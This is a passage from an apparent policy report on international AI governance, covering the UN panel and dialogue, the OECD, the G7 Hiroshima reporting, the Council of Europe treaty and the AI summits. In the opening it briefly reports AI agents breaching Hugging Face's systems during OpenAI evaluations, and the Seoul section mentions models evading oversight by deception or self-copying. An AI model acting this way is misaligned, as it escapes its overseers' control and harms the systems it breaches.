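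The panel looks stronger on independence from governments. Tucker and colleagues were unsure whether the panel sets its own agenda. In July it named the environment and child safety among the planned subjects for its briefs, but the first brief, published in September, was the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It was about AI agents that, while OpenAI was evaluating them, breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. So the panel could evidently change its plans in response to events.

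Unlike the AI panel, the UN's climate panel has governments approve the summary of each report line by line. This gives them a chance to weaken the summary, and a full cycle takes six to seven years. The AI panel avoids both problems, but its report is easier for governments to disown because they haven't approved any of it.

### The first Global Dialogue

Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS) put the number above 170 in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026). More than 60 ministers attended, along with over 1,000 companies, universities, campaign groups and other organizations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption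 and economic growth.

The meeting produced no negotiated rules. El Salvador and Estonia, whose UN ambassadors chaired it, issued a summary of what they had heard. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four points on which the co-chairs saw views converging:

- AI can do a great deal for development, provided that governments weigh the risks and that countries build capacity as well as gaining access.
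- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries benefit, and closing them takes sustained investment.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Few governments, if any, would disagree with any of these four points. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI was one of the meeting's four themes, but none of the points deals with testing or controlling advanced models.

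The consultations beforehand help to explain why. Over six months, governments, companies, researchers and campaigners sent in more than 1,500 written submissions. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, helped to run the dialogue. Its *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The ranking covers only those who chose to write, so it does not establish the priorities of all 193 governments.

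The panel's findings suggest that countries need technical capacity to make AI safe, so governments that focus on growth may not be leaving safety to others. Most countries lack the technical staff to assess a frontier model and can do little about its safety until they have them. Models also produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. A health ministry in Ethiopia, for example, would need people and data to test a translation system, and these would add to both its capacity and its safety.

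Building capacity costs money, and the South Centre, an intergovernmental organization of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026). The dialogue has no fund, so governments that want computing power will have to look for it elsewhere.

### Everyone included, nobody bound

The UN dialogue is open to every state and requires no commitments from any of them. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, think this is too little. They welcome the wider participation and note that more than half of the written submissions came from Asia and Africa. But researchers and campaigners have documented many of AI's harms for years, and the UN has no authority to turn further discussion into enforceable commitments. Aneja and Gupta want the dialogue to work towards mandatory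 disclosures and "enforceable red lines" for companies and governments.

The argument for keeping the panel's duties weak is that obligations would drive states away. The February 2026 vote only partly supports this. China, Russia, the European Union and most developing countries backed a panel that places no obligations on them, and it is hard to imagine the same majority for one with inspection powers. Yet the United States, which has the most advanced AI companies, voted against the panel even in this weak form.

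A body without powers can do useful work when countries need a common set of facts or a shared vocabulary for reporting accidents, since nobody gains by cheating. But a country could gain by breaking a promise not to build a dangerous model. The panel can't make such cheating more likely to be caught, because it relies on published research and on what companies disclose. The dialogue has no penalties, and military AI, where rivals trust each other least, is excluded.

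The resolution schedules one more session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI, which their predecessors did not have to do. These understandings would be much weaker than a treaty, but governments would have to agree on the wording. They will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when members may decide whether the panel and the dialogue continue. The panel members' terms run until February 2029, so they could outlast the dialogue to which the panel is supposed to report.

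## The OECD partnership and the G7 Hiroshima Process

Like the UN dialogue, the OECD and the Group of Seven (G7) impose no binding duties on AI, but they work with far fewer governments. The G7 is a yearly summit of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The OECD wrote a definition of AI that the EU later put into law, and the G7 wrote a code of conduct that AI companies now publish reports on.

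### The OECD Principles

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. A group of more than 50 experts met four times to prepare it, and ministers adopted it in May 2019. The OECD's 36 members at the time signed up, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). A month later the G20, which includes China, Russia and India, endorsed principles drawn from the Recommendation.

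The Recommendation contains five principles for everyone who develops or uses AI: AI should benefit people and the planet, respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, be transparent, be safe and secure, and have someone accountable for it. Under five further recommendations, governments should invest in research, build data and computing infrastructure, adapt their rules, prepare workers and cooperate with one another. In May 2024 the OECD revised the text to cover disinformation and misuse. It also added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm, but did not specify who decides when that is necessary.

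An OECD Decision binds every member that does not abstain. A Recommendation is only a political commitment, so a government that adheres to one gives up no legal sovereignty, although the OECD expects it to do its best to implement it.

The OECD relies on mild peer review rather than enforcement. Governments report what they are doing and can compare themselves with others. Twice a year, the OECD asks officials in about 70 jurisdictions to update a public database of AI policies. A working party of government delegates discusses progress, and the next full review is due to the OECD's governing Council by 2029.

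The OECD (2024) found in its review of the Principles' first five years that 41 of the 46 adhering governments had a national AI strategy, compared with only a few countries in 2017. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye reported drawing on the Principles, but governments everywhere were taking up AI in those years, so the increase doesn't prove that the Principles caused it. Some governments complained that the Principles were too general to turn into practical measures. The review's evidence was also thin in places, with 17 respondents answering its question about the opportunities of generative AI and only seven answering the one about risks.

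Countries outside the OECD may also adhere to its Recommendation on AI. Eight had done so by December 2023, including Brazil, Egypt, Singapore and Ukraine. When Saudi Arabia followed in June 2025, Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) put the number at ten. Adhering does not give these countries a vote in the OECD Council, which revises the text.

### How a definition travels

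The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. The inference requirement excludes a payroll program that multiplies hours by a fixed wage, because the program only follows a rule its programmer wrote. The definition does cover a program that ranks job candidates, if it infers the rankings from what it learned from past applications.

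The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023, partly because of generative AI. It added "content" to the list of outputs, which makes clear that the definition covers systems that generate text or images. It also recognized that a system's objectives may be implicit and that some systems keep changing after release.

The OECD reported that the drafters of both the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI treaty had adopted its new definition of an AI system by April 2024. The definition is not binding in the OECD Recommendation, but in the AI Act it helps determine which products fall under rules that regulators can enforce with fines. A software company in Nairobi that sells to European customers has to work with this definition, although Kenya's government had no vote on it.

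The OECD's wording can spread without enforcement, as in the standards game described earlier, because a country that writes its own definition mainly creates difficulties for its own exporters. Courts may still interpret the same words differently, since those outside the EU are free to disagree with the EU's Court of Justice.

### The Global Partnership on AI

Fourteen countries and the EU founded the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) in June 2020. The OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026) describes the partnership's purpose as supporting AI "consistent with human rights, fundamental freedoms, and democratic values". The founders included India, Mexico and Singapore, so membership has extended beyond the West from the start.

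In July 2024 the partnership merged with the OECD's work on AI. According to the OECD, the merged body took in all 38 OECD members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, bringing the total to 46 countries, and the EU also takes part. OECD staff serve as the secretariat. Members meet twice a year in a plenary that approves the work programme, and more than 500 outside experts contribute advice and research.

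According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, a new member must adhere to the OECD Recommendation, show that it actively promotes responsible AI "grounded in human rights" at home and abroad and can nominate qualified experts, and pay €20,000 a year. The fee would deter few governments, and even if all 46 countries paid it, the total would be under €1 million, which buys very little computing power. Existing members decide on each application by consensus, so any one of them can keep a country out.

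The human-rights condition is in tension with non-interference because it invites other governments to judge what an applicant does at home. In practice they seem to judge leniently. Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy without an elected national legislature, yet it became a member eight months after adhering to the Recommendation. GPAI (2026) welcomed it in a statement that called expansion "on the basis of shared values" an important objective. Members may be judging a country's AI policy rather than its political system, or they may have wanted a wealthy state with large plans for AI. In either case, membership now indicates less about a government's politics than the founding language implies.

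India, Senegal and Serbia also joined on easier terms. They belonged to the merged partnership from the start, although none was among the eight countries outside the OECD that had adhered to its AI Recommendation by the end of 2023.

### The Hiroshima code and its reports

G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023, in response to the rapid spread of generative AI. In October they issued a code of conduct for organizations that develop advanced systems, and by December they had endorsed a wider framework that combined the code with principles for everyone who works with AI. The code lists 11 voluntary actions, including identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly, helping people recognize AI-generated content and developing technical standards.

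In March 2024 the G7's technology ministers committed to monitoring how companies apply the code, and they asked the OECD for a method. The resulting questionnaire, launched in February 2025, has 39 questions. Companies choose whether to answer, and the OECD publishes their answers in full.

Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, studied the 24 reports submitted by late November 2025. Nine came from Japan and seven from the United States. None came from Britain, France or Italy, although all three belong to the G7. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part (OECD, 2025), but so did three firms with fewer than ten employees.

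The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages and are hard to compare. Thirteen organizations described company-wide practices, another ten combined these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Many described red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), but they rarely gave error rates or test scores. Most did not clearly separate current practices from planned ones.

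Bogen and colleagues attribute part of this to the questions, many of which took the form "Does your organization do X?" A company can answer such a question without explaining how it does X. They also found that some developers of the largest models gave less detail than smaller firms, although these developers face the most scrutiny and have the most staff to write reports. They linked instead to their own published documents, which they can change later.

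The OECD confirms that a company is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but nobody checks whether the answers are true. The OECD may remove a company from its public list for giving false information, but someone else would first have to discover it. A company that exaggerates its precautions therefore runs little risk of getting caught.

Bogen and colleagues found that filling in the questionnaire helped organizations notice gaps in their procedures and settle who was responsible for what. Business customers can also use the reports to question suppliers. These benefits don't depend on outside checks, but they mostly go to companies that already want to improve.

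### The 2026 update and the Évian summit

The OECD released a simpler version of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026. It distinguishes companies that build models from those that build applications or only use them, and it covers AI agents. Some questions now combine tick-boxes with written answers, so a reader can count how many organizations report a given practice.

More than 50 organizations promised to use the new version. The OECD's list (2026) includes Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, along with the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Anthropic and Google, which both reported in 2025, are not on it. OECD's *Inside AI risk management* counted 31 reports between June and September 2026, so at least 20 of the organizations had not yet submitted one. The cut-off for the OECD's next analysis has moved from 1 September 2026 to 15 January 2027, which gives them more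 time. Reports from a wider range of organizations may spread good habits, but a school or a transport operator can reveal little about the risks of frontier models.

The new questionnaire also overlaps with European law. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared the two in June 2026 and found that 80% of the questions concern matters that EU rules also cover. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* reports that 58% of those questions, or a little under half of the whole questionnaire, strongly or partly matched the EU's requirements. A company that has prepared evidence for European regulators can therefore reuse much of it. The public also benefits, because Hiroshima reports are published in full.

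Less than three weeks after the update, G7 leaders met at Évian in France. Tanner and colleagues point out that the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima Process. The leaders adopted nine declarations. In one, on protecting children online, they called for age-appropriate AI systems, joint measures against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and compatible rules among advanced economies. They also discussed supply chains, AI infrastructure and sharing information about incidents, and had a working lunch with technology executives, including the heads of leading AI companies.

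The process continued despite the omission, since the OECD runs the questionnaire and companies kept submitting reports all summer. But the G7 host changes each year, and each brings its own priorities. Companies report largely to improve their reputation with governments and customers, and that benefit will probably shrink if heads of government lose interest.

### Rules for absent countries

Supporters of clubs of like-minded states usually argue that they can agree faster and in more detail. Some evidence supports the claim about speed. The OECD's ministers adopted the Principles about eight months after the expert group first met, and the G7 issued its code a little over five months after starting the Hiroshima Process. UN members took eleven months after the Global Digital Compact to settle just the terms of a panel and a dialogue. However, the OECD and G7 texts are voluntary, which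 makes agreement easier, and UNESCO's 193 members also agreed on a recommendation of their own.

The claim about detail fits the Hiroshima Process better than the OECD Principles. The Process's 39 questions are far more specific than the four points of convergence from Geneva, whereas adherents to the OECD Principles found those principles too general.

Critics object that such clubs make rules for countries that had no say in them. Senegal is the only African member of the Global Partnership. Guey and colleagues scored institutions from 0 to 2 on how much they emphasize closing the gap between rich and poor countries. The partnership scored 1, and the OECD Principles and the Hiroshima Process each scored 0. The zero is harsh for the Principles, which call for inclusive growth and cooperation with developing countries, though they offer no money for either. China has made use of the complaint.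 According to Tanner and colleagues, at this year's launch of WAICO its government presented China as a partner in building up other countries' capabilities, in contrast to an exclusive club.

Countries outside the OECD and the G7 do not have to adopt their texts, so they keep their legal sovereignty. But a company in Nairobi must still follow the OECD's definition of an AI system to sell in Europe.

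The clubs have also tried to bring more governments in. Japan launched a Friends Group for the Hiroshima Process in May 2024 with 49 countries and regions, most of them OECD members, according to *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. By January 2026 it had 57 countries and one region. France invited Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea to join the discussions at Évian. These arrangements widen support for the code, but the G7 had already written it when governments joined the Friends Group. The Global Partnership's AI Policy Toolkit, now available online, goes further because members developed it with countries outside the partnership. It advises governments on how to benefit from AI but does not set rules for developers.

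Companies face a narrower entry rule than governments. A company can submit a Hiroshima report only if its home country belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership, or adheres to the OECD Recommendation. A government can therefore support the process as a Friend while its companies remain ineligible. Developers based in China, the second-largest source of notable AI models, are also ineligible. China could change this by adhering to the Recommendation, as the OECD invites every non-member to do. In 2019 China accepted the G20 principles, which came from the Recommendation.

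## The Council of Europe's AI treaty

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI will be legally binding on every state that ratifies it, once enough have done so. The OECD's principles and the G7's code are not legally binding. As a "framework" treaty, the convention sets general duties and leaves the details to national law and possible later agreements. Several of its 36 articles, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), limit what the others require.

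### Who wrote it and who may join

The Council of Europe has 46 member states, 27 of which also belong to the EU. All 46 accept the European Convention on Human Rights, which a court in Strasbourg applies. They negotiated the AI treaty with the European Commission, which spoke for the EU, and with eleven other states: Canada, Mexico and the United States, four countries further south (Argentina, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay), and Australia, Israel, Japan and the Holy See. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) describes the eleven as sharing its values and aims. China, India and Russia took no part. The talks began in earnest in spring 2023 and ended in March 2024, and the treaty opened for signature in Vilnius that September.

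Those eleven states can sign and ratify on the same terms as European states. Any other country outside the Council of Europe needs an invitation. The Council's Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, can issue one only after the treaty enters into force, by a two-thirds majority and with the agreement of every existing party. Kenya, for example, cannot join today, and a single party could keep it out later. Hoxtell (2025) therefore overstates the treaty's openness in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* by calling it "universally open to accession".

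A non-European party would participate equally in the treaty's own meetings and would contribute to their cost. It would not sit on the Committee of Ministers, which has to approve any amendment.

### Signatures and ratifications

The Dutch Treaty Database lists these 21 signatories:

- Fifteen Council of Europe members outside the EU: Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.
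- Five of the eleven other negotiating states: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.
- The EU, which signed as a single party.

Only the EU has ratified the treaty, which it did on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

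The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification does not count towards the three that must come from members. If Canada, Japan, the United States and Uruguay all ratified, the treaty would have the five ratifications it needs in total but would still not be in force. The three member ratifications will probably have to come from the fifteen European signatories. Switzerland is one candidate, and the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) describes a September conference in Zurich that was due to discuss the country's path to ratification. Because of the three-month wait, if the last necessary ratification came on 15 December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

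### The clauses that protect sovereignty

Parties must ensure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from design to retirement. The treaty sets out principles such as privacy, equality and transparency, and requires parties to assess risks and provide remedies. It creates no new human rights. Several clauses leave much to each government's discretion.

The first concerns national security. A party "shall not be required" to apply the treaty to AI activities that protect its national security interests, whoever carries them out. The exemption comes with an understanding that such activities respect international law and democratic institutions. A government may still choose to apply the treaty to its intelligence services.

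The treaty does not cover national defence at all. The drafters took the wording of this exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which excludes defence from the organization's work. Other international law still applies to armed forces that use AI.

Research and development are also exempt until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A frontier model in a company's laboratory is therefore mostly outside the treaty, although parties are supposed to share information about risks found in research.

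Governments also choose how to carry out their duties at home. Many of these duties are to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a country whose privacy and discrimination laws already meet the treaty's requirements need not pass new ones. Administrative guidance and court decisions can also count as measures. A party only has to assess for itself whether a ban on dangerous uses of AI is needed.

The treaty allows only one reservation, which is for federal states, so no party can join but exclude, for example, the article on remedies. Under the reservation, a federal government may accept the treaty's duties for itself and only recommend them to its states or provinces where the constitution gives it no power to impose them. This could matter a lot in the United States, where most police officers work for cities, counties and states.

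The treaty leaves governments' legal sovereignty intact. It does more to limit their freedom from outside interference, because they must protect judicial independence and the separation of powers from misuse of AI and report to one another on how they apply the treaty. It provides no computing power or models, so it does little for digital sovereignty in the European sense.

### The dispute over private companies

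Negotiators argued most about whether the treaty should cover private companies. Hoxtell gives the fullest account, drawing on press reports and seven interviews, most of them with people who took part in the negotiations.

The United States insisted from the start that it could accept binding rules only for public authorities and companies working on their behalf. Congress had not passed a general AI law, and the Biden administration could direct federal agencies but had little power over other companies. Britain, Canada and Japan supported the American position. They wanted the treaty to leave companies out unless a party opted to include them.

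The European Commission wanted the reverse, an opt-out under which companies would be covered by default, as in the EU AI Act, unless a party exempted them. But many EU governments, including those of France, Germany and Spain, cared more about attracting members than about strict wording. They risked little by this, since the AI Act would apply to companies in their markets anyway. The United States had no vote in the negotiating committee, but it could refuse to sign, and the Europeans wanted its signature.

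The final text requires every party to "address risks and impacts" from private uses of AI, and to declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". Hoxtell describes this as a victory for the opt-in. Rotenberg, who took part in the drafting, describes it in *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2025) as two ways of complying. Rotenberg's description is closer to the text, because no party may leave companies out altogether. In practice the difference may be small, since the Council of Europe accepts that voluntary measures can be enough.

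Only three signatories have declared how they will apply the treaty to companies. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them directly, and the EU will do the same through the AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". The other signatories can wait until they ratify, and any party may change its declaration later.

American officials wanted the treaty to cover national security, partly so that governments with poor human-rights records, such as China's, could not join without accepting limits on their security services. The Commission resisted this because EU governments had kept national security out of the AI Act and had not given it a mandate to negotiate on the subject. The Americans resisted rules on companies for a similar reason, since they lacked the authority at home to accept them.

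Campaigners and companies had less influence. Governments kept them out of the drafting group, though 68 of their representatives could attend the full meetings. Campaigners still helped secure the requirement for risk assessments and the reference to international law in the national security clause. Company attendance fell considerably after a draft came out in July 2023. By then it was clear that the treaty would place no direct duties on companies.

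### One system, three users

Suppose the treaty is in force, and police in a country that is party to it use a facial-recognition system to find suspects in camera footage. A warehouse company there uses the same system to record when its workers arrive and leave.

The treaty applies in full to the police, including when they use an AI system to identify people. The government must ensure that someone assesses the system's risks, such as misidentifying members of some ethnic groups more often than others, and must require testing before first use where appropriate. A person arrested after a false match must be able to get enough information to contest the decision and must have an authority to complain to, though the treaty requires remedies only as far as the country's other international obligations do. An independent body must oversee compliance with these duties. The same duties apply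 if the police hire a security firm to run the system.

The government's declaration determines how the treaty applies to the warehouse. If the government made Norway's choice, the treaty's principles and obligations cover the employer's use of the system. A worker who loses pay because the cameras failed to recognize her should be able to find out what happened and challenge it. If the government made Ukraine's choice, it still has to address the risk, but it could rely on existing data-protection law or a voluntary code for employers. That law might give the worker good protection or very little.

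If an intelligence agency uses the system to follow suspected foreign spies, the government need not apply any of the treaty's duties, including those on risk assessment and complaints. Other human-rights law still applies. In a Council of Europe country, for example, such surveillance must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate.

The treaty's national security exemption depends on the purpose of the activity. The treaty applies if a security agency lends its AI system to the police to catch burglars, but the exemption may cover police who use their own system to follow a spy. The government makes this judgement first, and the treaty provides no international judge who could overrule it.

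### What happens if a party does not comply

Once the treaty is in force, the governments that have joined will meet as a Conference of the Parties, which has no fixed timetable. They can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the text, propose amendments, hold public hearings and help to settle disputes. The recommendations are not binding, but the Council of Europe expects parties to consider them in good faith. An amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it. The Conference cannot inspect a police database, hear a complaint from a citizen or impose a fine.

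If the police in the example never assess their system, the first check is the country's own independent oversight body, which should have the power to act. Other governments might learn of the failure from the report that each party must write about itself within two years of joining and periodically after that. Another party could then raise a dispute, which the two would try to settle by negotiation or with the Conference's help. The treaty provides no court or penalty if that fails. A party can also leave the treaty with a little over three months' notice.

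Other governments also have little reason to press for compliance. In the restraint game, a country that cheats harms its partner, which can respond by racing too. But a government that misuses facial recognition mostly harms its own people, and its partners cannot sensibly punish it by misusing AI against their own. Compliance therefore depends mainly on domestic courts and regulators, which are often weakest where abuse is most likely.

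People in Council of Europe countries can also take a case under the European Convention on Human Rights to the court in Strasbourg, whose judgments bind governments. One of Hoxtell's interviewees thought the court's judges could consult the AI treaty's explanatory report. People in Canada, Japan or the United States cannot bring cases against their own governments there.

### Did the exemptions empty the treaty?

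Critics argue that the treaty is weakest where AI does the most harm. Companies design and run most AI systems, yet the treaty lets governments cover companies through voluntary measures. The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, regretted that the text "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. Campaigners also feared that governments would use national security as a blanket excuse for abuses. Governments may rely on existing laws, so one whose laws are already reasonable could ratify the treaty and change almost nothing.

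The treaty's defenders reply that a stricter treaty would have had fewer members. EU countries were already getting detailed rules from the AI Act, so the treaty could add most by bringing in other countries. Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States signed the looser text. Earlier Council of Europe treaties also spread well beyond Europe. Rotenberg counts 76 parties to the Council's cybercrime convention and nine non-member states that ratified its data-protection convention. The AI treaty's slow start is not unusual, since the data-protection convention opened for signature in 1981 and entered into force only in 1985.

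The states that asked for the concessions have signed the treaty, but none has ratified it so far. Hoxtell thinks the United States is highly unlikely to ratify under the Trump administration. If Britain, Canada and Japan do not ratify either, the Europeans will have gained very little by weakening the text.

The treaty covers police forces, courts, border agencies and welfare offices, all of which use AI to make decisions about people, so calling it empty goes too far. In a country without an AI law, a duty to assess such systems and let people challenge the resulting decisions could be a real change. The critics have a stronger case on frontier AI. Even if the United States ratified the treaty, it could choose "other appropriate measures" for its companies, and a developer in California might not have to do anything new.

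## The AI summits and the network of government evaluators

The Council of Europe's treaty barely covers frontier models before their release. Britain held a summit on frontier models at Bletchley Park ten months before the treaty opened for signature. Three more summits followed, each with a different host, guest list and theme. The series has no charter or permanent staff, but it led to a scientific report and a network of government bodies that test AI models.

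### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain hosted the first summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries took part, including Brazil, China, India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States, along with the EU. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), they warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or unintentional. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

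On the second day a smaller group met to discuss safety testing. *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023) lists ten countries, the EU and companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but not China. The same ten countries and the EU made up the leaders' session at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Almost from the start, then, fewer countries took part in the work on testing than joined in the warnings.

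Leaders at the Seoul summit called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals" in the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). They also promised to protect democratic values and supported the creation of AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced models.

A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU described severe risks in much more detail. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024) gives two examples. A model might help non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might "evade human oversight", for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit. China attended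 the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement (MLex, 2024).

### Paris and New Delhi

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, which drew participants from more than 100 countries. The copy of the final statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. The statement puts wider access to AI first among its priorities and sets no thresholds for severe risk. The signatories commended the earlier summits' work on safety, but the only risk they themselves named was to "information integrity". A footnote in the French presidency's copy, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (AI Action Summit, 2025), limits the text to civil uses of AI.

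China signed the summit statement in Paris, while the United States and Britain refused. The US vice-president, JD Vance, warned at the summit that "excessive regulation" would deter innovation, according to DW (2025). The British government, by contrast, wanted more clarity about global governance and more attention to national security, as HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reported.

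India named its February 2026 summit the AI Impact Summit. It was the first in the series to be held in the Global South (Nolan, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). The declaration had 88 endorsers when the meeting closed (News On AIR, *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration*, 2026), and others joined later. The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 90 countries, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia, plus the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Nigeria and South Africa, which had signed in Paris, are not on the list. The ministry gives no reason, and they may just not have signed yet.

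The New Delhi endorsers praised "wide-scale adoption" of AI and its potential for economic growth. Their declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never mentions "risk". Its closest equivalent to the Bletchley warning is a note on the importance of understanding "potential security aspects". Companies, which had made Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, also changed their emphasis. In New Delhi they made Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which concern evidence about jobs and how people use AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026).

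| Summit text | Countries behind it | United States | China | Wording on national control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 | Yes | Yes | "national circumstances" |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 27 | Yes | No | "our respective jurisdictions" |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 | No | Yes | "ownership of their transition strategies" |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 | Yes | Yes | "respecting national sovereignty" |

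None of these texts threatens any country's legal sovereignty, and governments used the word only in New Delhi. The Seoul wording probably matters most in practice. Ministers there accepted a role in promoting outside evaluation of frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions". That leaves this role, for each model, to the government of the country where its developer is based, usually the United States or China.

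The hosts' priorities explain why the warnings faded better than the growing number of countries does. Bletchley produced the strongest warning even with China, India and Nigeria taking part, and the United States, which had signed that warning, rejected the much milder Paris text after a change of president. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI* describes each summit as reflecting the character of its host, with existential risk as the focus at Bletchley and development and inclusion in New Delhi. Agreeing on a warning also commits a government to very little, whereas the thresholds that ministers in Seoul had started to work towards could have been costly for their companies. The Paris summit did not take up that work.

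Switzerland will hold the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, about seven weeks after the UN dialogue meets in New York. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and safe use is one of two priorities, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (Switzerland's Federal Office of Communications, 2026). BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host* reports that the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, wants the summit to deal with international law and has urged smaller nations to "organise" so that a few major powers do not control AI governance. The United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028.

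### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also agreed to support a report on the science of advanced AI, now called the International AI Safety Report. Britain commissioned it, and the British AI Security Institute provides its secretariat. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel. An interim version came out just before the Seoul summit, and full editions followed shortly before the Paris and New Delhi summits.

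About 30 governments, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominate someone to the advisory panel for the International AI Safety Report. The nominees comment on drafts but cannot remove passages, because Yoshua Bengio and a separate group of researchers write the report and decide what goes into it.

The members of the UN panel, by contrast, are themselves responsible for its report, and the General Assembly votes on their appointment. The summit report needs no such vote, so no majority can stop it, but most governments have no nominee. It is also narrower, covering what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and the methods for managing them, while the UN panel also deals with economic opportunities and the gap between rich and poor countries. Neither the summit report nor the UN panel recommends policies.

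### Ten evaluators

The network of evaluators grew out of the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024), which the EU and the ten countries in the leaders' session adopted. Germany and Italy were among those countries and seemed likely to join the network, but in September 2024 the US government announced that Kenya would be the final member for the time being, leaving both out (CSIS, *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, 2024).

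The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its mission statement calls the members "technical organisations" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Participants at the launch announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, according to *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024).

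Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* called China "notable by its absence". China has some of the world's leading AI developers, so a lack of technical capacity cannot be the reason. The network's founders came from the small group that had met at Bletchley without China, and they had just promised to promote democratic values.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name dropped the word "safety", as the British and American institutes had done with their own names earlier that year. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the network's "evolving priorities" and said that public trust was vital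 to the adoption of AI. The network still studies safety, and its joint tests are the best evidence of what it does.

### A test in ten languages

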